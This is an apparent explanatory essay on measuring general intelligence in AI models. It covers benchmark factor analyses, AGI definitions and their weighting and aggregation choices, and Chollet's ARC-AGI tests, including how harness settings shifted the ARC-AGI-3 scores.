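Children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Psychologists avoid this effect of age in intelligence testing by comparing people of similar age, but samples of AI models often mix small, old models with large, new ones.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a set of abilities have nothing to do with one another, but developers improve all of them every year. Each test score is the sum of a part that depends on the model's release date, with a standard deviation of 20 points across the sample, and an independent part with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between any two tests is then

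r = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

The first principal component of five such tests would capture 84% of the variance, but scores on the tests would be uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

Release dates explain only part of the factor. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the average correlation among his 19 models fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models of the same age can still differ greatly in scale, since a company may release a large model and a small one in the same week. Kearns therefore adjusted for the number of parameters, which reduced his average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about as strong as the correlations between human mental tests. But parameters are only one part of scale, because a developer can also train a model for longer or on better data.

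Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. In his data, size explained a little under half of the variation in that factor. When he included size in his statistical model and also transformed the scores, two factors of similar strength replaced the dominant one. But he got almost the same two factors when he transformed the scores and left size out, so the split seems to come mainly from the transformation. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Whether an analysis finds one dominant factor or two of similar strength can therefore depend on a choice of scale that is unrelated to how the models work.

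The models' shared origins also make the evidence weaker than the number of models suggests. Many entries on public leaderboards are adapted or merged versions of a few original models, so 4,000 entries provide far fewer than 4,000 independent cases. Even models from rival companies are trained on much of the same internet text, usually with similar methods. If a model is trained in mathematics and law on the same collection of text, a larger or cleaner collection would improve both.

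**Developers' choices** also affect scores. Hardy and colleagues found that the submitter's identity accounted for about 9% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. They warn that this does not measure the submitter's skill, since it also reflects unrecorded differences in training data and methods. Companies can tune their models for the benchmarks they know customers and journalists will look at. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models do this more aggressively than other developers.

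A general factor might therefore measure the total effort and money that went into a model. It would resemble a country's income, which helps predict the quality of both its roads and its hospitals but is not an ability to build either. Such a factor would still be useful for forecasting, but it would give no reason to expect improvement on a task that developers had not worked on.

Evidence from training models for one skill would be more informative than further correlations, and Hardy and colleagues have some from models tuned to follow instructions. In their statistical model, the tuned models scored 1.8 units higher than other models on the part of the score specific to an instruction-following benchmark. They scored about 1.0 unit lower on the part specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, although this second estimate varied a lot between samples of questions. For comparison,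 a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by about 1.05 units. So tuning could move two abilities in opposite directions, while size raised performance on all the benchmarks together. However, the study compared existing models rather than running an experiment, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

Epoch suggests checking whether the general factor predicts results on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because companies rarely disclose all of a model's training data.

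### How uneven are the best models?

Models and people have to take the same tests to show whether a model's abilities are balanced by human standards, because comparing models only with one another can't show this. The table gives the best AI performance on each ability as of late summer 2026. These results may come from different models, and no single model of that date could do better on any ability.

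| Ability | Human reference | Best AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 81% for experts in the field, 22% for skilled people from other fields | 95% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | 61% for experts | 88% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons (WMDP) | 43% for experts | 81% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | Average people and experts | Probably above the average person, below experts |
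| Long tasks on a computer | Skilled non-specialists | About level, but few people have taken the tests |
| Handling everyday objects | Most adults do it without effort | Not covered by the ECI |
| Learning from one week's work to the next | Most employees do it | Not covered by the ECI |

The high scores at the top come from questions where it helps to know a whole field. An expert who scores 43% on the chemistry questions may still be much better than a model at planning and running an experiment. Models have been improving quickly at visual puzzles, so that entry may understate how well the newest ones do.

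The last two rows have no scores because none of the main benchmarks in Epoch's components tests whether a model can control a robot, or whether it can keep what it learns on a job and use it weeks later. Other evidence suggests weaknesses in both. The robot arms that V-JEPA 2 controlled only picked up and placed objects, and Demis Hassabis still considers continual learning an unsolved problem. A model's rank on the ECI is little evidence of either ability, and an average that leaves them out will make the model's abilities look more even than they are.

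A single scale of ability does not fit both people and AI models. In the ECI formula, a more capable test-taker has a higher expected score on every test, so a test-taker who does better than another on ARC-AGI should also do better on GPQA Diamond. Graduates in science and engineering scored about 98% on ARC-AGI, while a model at GPT-5's level should score 72%. But skilled people working outside their own field scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly less than they would get by guessing among four answers, while GPT-5 scored more than 80%. The first result would place people above GPT-5 on the scale, and the second would place them below it. No position fits both results, however Epoch sets the difficulties and slopes. Newer models have largely caught up on ARC-AGI, but the same contradiction arises wherever people lead on one test and models on another.

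### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should expect this kind of unevenness. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they reject the "linear model", the view that AI progresses from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence and that every mind has a place on one line.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. It may do well with some goals and environments and badly with others. To turn its performance into one number, someone has to divide tasks into types, decide how much each type matters and choose a rule for combining the results. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary, and that if one scoring system gives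 a machine an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible one will give it a very different score.

They call an intelligence **familiar** to the extent that it resembles ours, whether outwardly, in how it behaves, or inwardly, in how it works. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. AI is the **strangest** intelligence people have met so far, because its construction, its environment and the origin of its goals differ so much from ours. Strange intelligences are likely to be superhuman at some tasks yet make mistakes that hardly any person would.

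Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture in a way that no person would notice and cause a program to label it as something absurd. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments indicating that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. They use this evidence against critics who take the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high IQ test score is enough to settle whether a system has general intelligence.

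Defenders of single scores can use the factor studies to make a strong reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on Howard Gardner for the claim that human abilities are weakly correlated, but most of the evidence contradicts it. Abilities are usually even more strongly correlated among AI models than among people.

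Strong correlations also make the choice of tests and weights matter less. Suppose two organisations each build an index by adding up ten tests, with no test in common, and every pair of the twenty tests correlates at 0.73, Epoch's median. The correlation between the two indexes would be

r = (100 × 0.73) / (10 + 90 × 0.73) ≈ 0.96

They would rank the models in almost the same order. If the tests correlated at only 0.1, the figure would be about 0.53, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint would be justified. So a single scale for comparing models on today's kinds of test is much less arbitrary than they claim.

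The reply does not extend to comparisons between models and people. A model that beats another at every task has the higher total under any choice of weights. But when a model beats a person at science questions and cannot pick up a cup, which of them has the higher total depends on the weights. The strong correlations among models do not show how a person's profile of abilities compares with a model's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest against the phrase "human-level" and weakest against the claim that this year's models are more capable than last year's.

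### How both findings can hold

Like g among people, a general factor among models reflects how their scores differ and doesn't measure how high those scores are. The table shows scores for three successive versions of an imaginary model, with 100 as the level of a typical adult on each ability.

| | Science questions | Visual puzzles | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 60 | 20 | 5 |
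| Second version | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Third version | 120 | 60 | 15 |

Each ability rises by its own fixed amount from one version to the next, so every correlation between abilities is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet the model also becomes more uneven. The gap between its best and worst abilities grows from 55 points in the first version to 105 in the third, which is better than a typical adult at science questions but very poor at handling objects.

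When the imaginary model would match an adult at all three tasks depends on how fast it learns to handle objects. At 5 points per version, it would need 17 more versions. Real models are less orderly, but the same reasoning applies to them. The ECI can rise steadily for years without the weakest abilities coming close to the human level.

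## Can breadth of ability be turned into one score?

With abilities this uneven, expressing generality as a single number requires choosing the tasks, how much each one counts and how heavily to penalize gaps. Depending on how one combines the same published results, GPT-5 scores 57%, 24% or 0% of the level required for AGI.

### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter made the broadest possible choice of tasks. Their universal intelligence score for an agent π is

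Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round. The possible reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, but the agent receives it only if its move differs from its previous one.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward. In this game, an agent that always alternates collects all the available reward, and one that moves at random can expect about half. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite, and it means they don't have to choose how much to weight later rewards relative to earlier ones.

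K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

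The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. The crude learner that outscores Deep Blue cannot master the up-and-down game because it considers each move separately from earlier ones. A version that considers its last two moves can master the game, so it scores higher.

Human scores are harder to estimate. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. So nobody knows which score corresponds to "human-level".

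### Why nobody can calculate it

An evaluator could deal with the infinite number of environments by testing a sample, but computing K is harder. To confirm that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this "halting problem" as the reason the measure is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) looks for a practical substitute, since the original cannot evaluate real agents directly.

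Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If the definition were a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Their point also applies to defining AGI by a list of benchmarks.

This answer does not help with the measure's other problem. K depends on a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

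Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere except in environments A and B. The first earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and the second does the reverse. In one language, A takes 5 bits to describe and B takes 15, while in another the lengths are reversed.

| | What A and B add to the first agent's score | What A and B add to the second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| First language | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03 | 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003 |
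| Second language | 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03 |

The first agent is more intelligent than the second in one language and less intelligent in the other. Hutter himself later concluded, with Leike, that this problem makes the measure "entirely subjective" (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that allowing only reference machines that are simple in some natural sense just moves the problem, because somebody has to choose another machine by which to judge simplicity.

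The weights also strongly favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If the rules of chess and a skilled opponent took 3,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻⁹⁰³ to the score. The measure covers nearly everything people might want a machine to do, but most of those tasks have a negligible effect on the score.

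### Levels of AGI

Legg also contributed to a more practical scheme at Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid called "Levels of AGI". The rows are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

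| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A spelling checker such as Grammarly is an Expert narrow system, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the Go program AlphaGo as a Virtuoso one. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, which made the models "Emerging AGI" overall. They thought "Competent AGI" best matched many earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's definition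 was closer to "Virtuoso AGI".

The grid separates breadth from skill and lets people with different definitions say which level they mean. But Morris and colleagues criticise an earlier definition for not specifying which tasks and which people it refers to, and they specify only the people. They compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

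That standard can be much more demanding than it sounds. For translating Finnish into Portuguese, the 50th percentile would be the middle of a small group of people who know both languages. Nobody matches the median skilled person in all of law, accountancy, translation and hundreds of other specialised tasks. If the list contained many such tasks, even a Competent AGI would have a wider range than any human, whereas many adults would qualify if the tasks were mostly everyday ones.

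"Most" is also hard to apply without an agreed way of counting. A system might write, translate and program well but be unable to plan a project or remember last week's work. It would pass three tasks out of five. If an evaluator split planning into budgets, schedules and staffing, the same system would pass three out of seven and no longer qualify. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard benchmark, which they do not supply.

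### DeepMind's profiles

In March 2026 DeepMind published a framework for choosing the tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg again co-wrote, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

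Evaluators would give a system a wide range of tasks that its developers had not seen, and an independent third party would check the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed. This produces a profile of ten numbers, which Burnell and colleagues do not combine into a total.

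Levels of AGI (2023) compares systems with skilled adults, while the new framework compares them with a general sample of people. An average bilingual translator would be near the middle of the first group but near the top of the second. A system could therefore look much better under the new framework without having improved.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but, as with Gardner's eight intelligences, few people would be above the median on all of them. If the correlation between abilities is again 0.5, only one person in eleven would be. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would likewise outperform only one person in eleven on all ten, and most people would beat it on at least one.

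The framework has not yet been used to assess any real system. Its sample profiles are imaginary, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create the missing tests.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

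*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does give a total score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To test for this, it scores ten abilities adapted from the CHC model, the standard hierarchy of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores the full 100 is an AGI by this definition.

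| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle in this assessment. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. The tests for this include recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation and summarising a draft the user shared the day before.

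Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but no fixed set of questions, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers. Anyone can grade a system and publish an estimate, but without fixed questions two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its list of abilities from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. But it adds that they can still choose how to adapt the human tests, weight the abilities and combine the results, and what kind of memory to allow.

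Graders' discretion over memory affects one of the most striking results. A model with a large context window can work with a long document or conversation, and one with a search tool can look things up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide a missing ability, and they doubt that a long context can replace memory on tasks that last for weeks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, as long as human volunteers get the same tools. They concede that a memory test with internet access would test searching instead. A grader who allowed a model to keep notes between conversations might well give it some of the ten points for storage.

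The total is also hard to relate to actual people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. The list includes calculus, musical judgement and finding a path through a maze, so plenty of well-educated adults would fall short. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

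Later papers have reused the scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, takes its figures from Hendrycks and colleagues' table. The 57% is the score of a model from August 2025, so it doesn't show how close the best systems are now.

### How much should each ability count?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to encourage breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. The points within each ability raise similar questions. Planning a trip that satisfies several constraints and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are each worth one point, while avoiding invented facts is worth four.

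Moderate changes to the weights move GPT-5's total by about ten points. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would give it a score of 66%, while tripling only the weight of memory storage would give it 47.5%.

Adding a category can matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch, movement and other physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to a sensory and motor category, on the grounds that the body is central to human thinking. Under that formula, a system with perfect scores for reasoning and language but no ability to sense or move would get 50%.

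GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so it scores higher under any set of weights that includes an ability it improved on. The weights do affect how far GPT-5 appears to be from 100%.

### How the combining rule decides the verdict

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Other scoring rules, such as the geometric mean, limit this. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. If one system scores 60% on all ten abilities and another scores 100% on six and 0% on four, both have an ordinary average of 60%, but their geometric means are 60% and 0%.

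| Rule | 60% on all ten | 100% on six, 0% on four |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 60% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 60% | 0% |
| At least 80% on most abilities | Fails | Passes |

The last rule works like the one in Levels of AGI, with an arbitrary threshold of 80%. The uneven system ranks higher under this rule because how badly a system does on the minority of tasks where it falls short doesn't affect the result. So the two systems are equal under one rule, the balanced one is better under two, and the uneven one is better under the last.

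Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises gaps without always collapsing to zero. He starts with a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The numbers s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more. Fourati averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. The balanced system in the example still gets 60%, but the uneven one gets only about 16%.

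He then applies this to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, although his mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than theirs.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

The 16% is misleading. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the calculation still works, and the 16% depends on which number he uses. Using a millionth of the full score gives 16%, while using 1% would give about 39% and using a trillionth about 4%. His main measure is much less sensitive to this choice, and would fall only from 24% to about 22% with a true zero.

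Fourati's measure rises sharply when a model first improves at an ability it lacked. He considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary mean would rise by only three points, but Fourati's score would rise from 24% to about 55%. A developer could therefore describe the same improvement as little change or as more than doubling progress towards AGI, depending on which score it reported.

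Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives GPT-5 than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on another hard test, close to the 7% his measure gives it. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are not on a common scale. Making the puzzles easier would raise the benchmark scores without changing how general the models are.

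Fourati's better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a weak one can limit what a system does with its strong ones. Reasoning, for example, can require working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, comparing the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. That system would score a little under 40% on Fourati's measure.

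But not every gap is equally disabling. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, which would reduce her geometric mean to zero and cut her score on Fourati's measure as severely as amnesia would. Few people would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A good rule would penalise missing abilities according to how much else depends on them. Neither equal weights nor a general penalty for unevenness does this.

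The level at which the penalty is applied matters too. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is a sum of scores for narrower abilities, including full marks for deduction and zero for adapting to an unstated rule. When Fourati replaces the sum with a weighted geometric mean, the reasoning score falls to 19%, and the auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost zero. He takes this as a sign that even his 24% is too generous. It could equally be a sign of a problem with the method, since almost any system or person will score zero on something if abilities are divided finely enough.

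Another approach sets a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requires every family to pass a threshold before the system can move up a level. A system therefore cannot make up for a lack of memory with excellent mathematics. Someone still has to choose the families and justify each threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing the profile as well as the total. A reader who sees only a total of 57% learns much less than one who also sees 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage.

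### Does a human list suit machines?

All these calculations start from abilities that psychologists identified in people. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this by saying that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and that the CHC model has more empirical support than any other account of human abilities. Testing basic abilities one by one also helps reveal when a system is using a strength to compensate for a weakness. And since they aim to define human-level AI, they have to compare machines with humans in some way.

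This is a good defence of using humans as the standard, but a weaker defence of using the CHC model. Its categories come from differences between people, so they can miss an ability that all healthy adults share equally. A machine could lack such an ability and still do well in every category.

Abilities also don't have to go together in machines the way they do in people. A person who knows a great deal must have been able to store new memories at some point, so wide knowledge is good evidence that a person's memory works. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for memory storage, because its knowledge came from training. A language model's wide knowledge is therefore little evidence that it will remember tomorrow what a user tells it today.

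DeepMind's list is less exposed to this problem because it also draws on neuroscience and on experiments about how people think, and it includes learning and attention as separate faculties. Burnell and colleagues still call it a starting point. They expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that some machines have abilities people lack, such as measuring distances with laser pulses. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it, so it is unclear how to count their reading in a comparison with humans.

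Burnell and colleagues say that a system that falls behind people on any of the ten faculties has clearly not matched human generality. But a system that passes all ten might still lack an ability that nobody thought to list. They therefore recommend also testing a system on the complete job it will do, where a missing ability can cause a failure even if no separate test measures it.

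## Can the ability to learn be measured instead?

A score for breadth measures what a system can do at the time of the test, however long it took to learn. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead. On the newest version of his test, the best AI score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep. Researchers can measure learning on a given set of tasks, but the results do not rank all learners in a single order.

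### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or giving the machine a lot of practice. One of its examples is OpenAI Five, a program that practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of the program's public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, and could presumably have learned other things instead, but we can't assume this about a machine.

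Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the contributions are averaged, with more weight on tasks that people value more. The three less familiar terms are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

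- priors are the part of that solution the system has before it starts;
- experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning;
- generalisation difficulty is the part that neither its starting knowledge nor the simplest program that fits the training examples would supply.

Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well. Each starts with 10% of the solution, and the difficulty is 0.5. The first needs experience worth 40% of the solution, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second absorbs information more slowly and needs experience worth 90%, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A system that could already do the task would score close to zero because it would have nothing to generalise.

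These quantities rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for building and testing machines.

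### Why Chollet accepts a human range

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to do well at other sports, so a set of fitness tests would produce a general factor much like g. Human bodies can also do many things they didn't evolve to do, such as climb Everest and play basketball. But they could not survive on Venus or in most of the universe, so Chollet calls their abilities general "only in a limited sense". He argues that the mind follows the same pattern.

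He gives examples of its limits. When people look for the longest tour through a set of dots instead of the shortest, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and almost helpless in four.

Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence must specify a range of tasks. He chooses the human range because it is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present, and he rejects universal intelligence as a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues treat his admission that people are specialised as an objection to his definition. But by "general" AI he means a system about as general as a human, so the admission does not contradict his definition.

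### What a solver does

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was Chollet's first attempt at a suitable test. Each task has about three pairs of coloured grids on average, and each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one sample task, the solver must complete a symmetrical pattern without being told that the task is about symmetry. If the left half of a row is red, blue, green, the right half must be green, blue, red.

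The tasks avoid language and school knowledge. They assume only the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from very early in life, which psychologists call core knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks often combine several rules. People take about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

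ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a typical successful human. For each level, the foundation divides the human's number of actions by the AI's, then squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

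### How well do people do?

Two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, according to the foundation's technical report on its 2024 contest. Ordinary people do less well. Participants in H-ARC, a 2024 study, averaged about 64% on the public evaluation tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) considers that study a robust source of human estimates. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people.

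The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. A typical person doesn't necessarily finish them all. The human reference for each level also excludes people who didn't complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rules make this one plausible.

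### Scores since 2020

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best 2024 entry reached 53.5%, and the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Part of the difference comes from spending on computing power, which the contests strictly limit.

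Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been much faster. The table gives scores under the foundation's standard conditions. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch in March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

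The launch scores depend slightly on the human baseline. The foundation first compared models with the second-best of ten human players, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead at that time with 0.37%. The foundation later changed the baseline, but every model scored below 1% under both versions.

### The same model with a different memory

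A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It gives the model each new situation, carries out the model's action and controls how much of the model's earlier moves and reasoning is included in its input.

OpenAI complained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

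The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's score of 30.2%. OpenAI's result doesn't show which model is better, because Opus 5 earned its score on a private set of games that the foundation describes as significantly harder than the public ones.

The foundation now reports scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several settings that control how much the model reasons before acting. Four of those settings appear here.

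| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness made more difference than any change in reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

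Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The human testers remembered their plans between moves, so the Provider Adapter harness gives a fairer comparison with people. It is also closer to how customers use the model.

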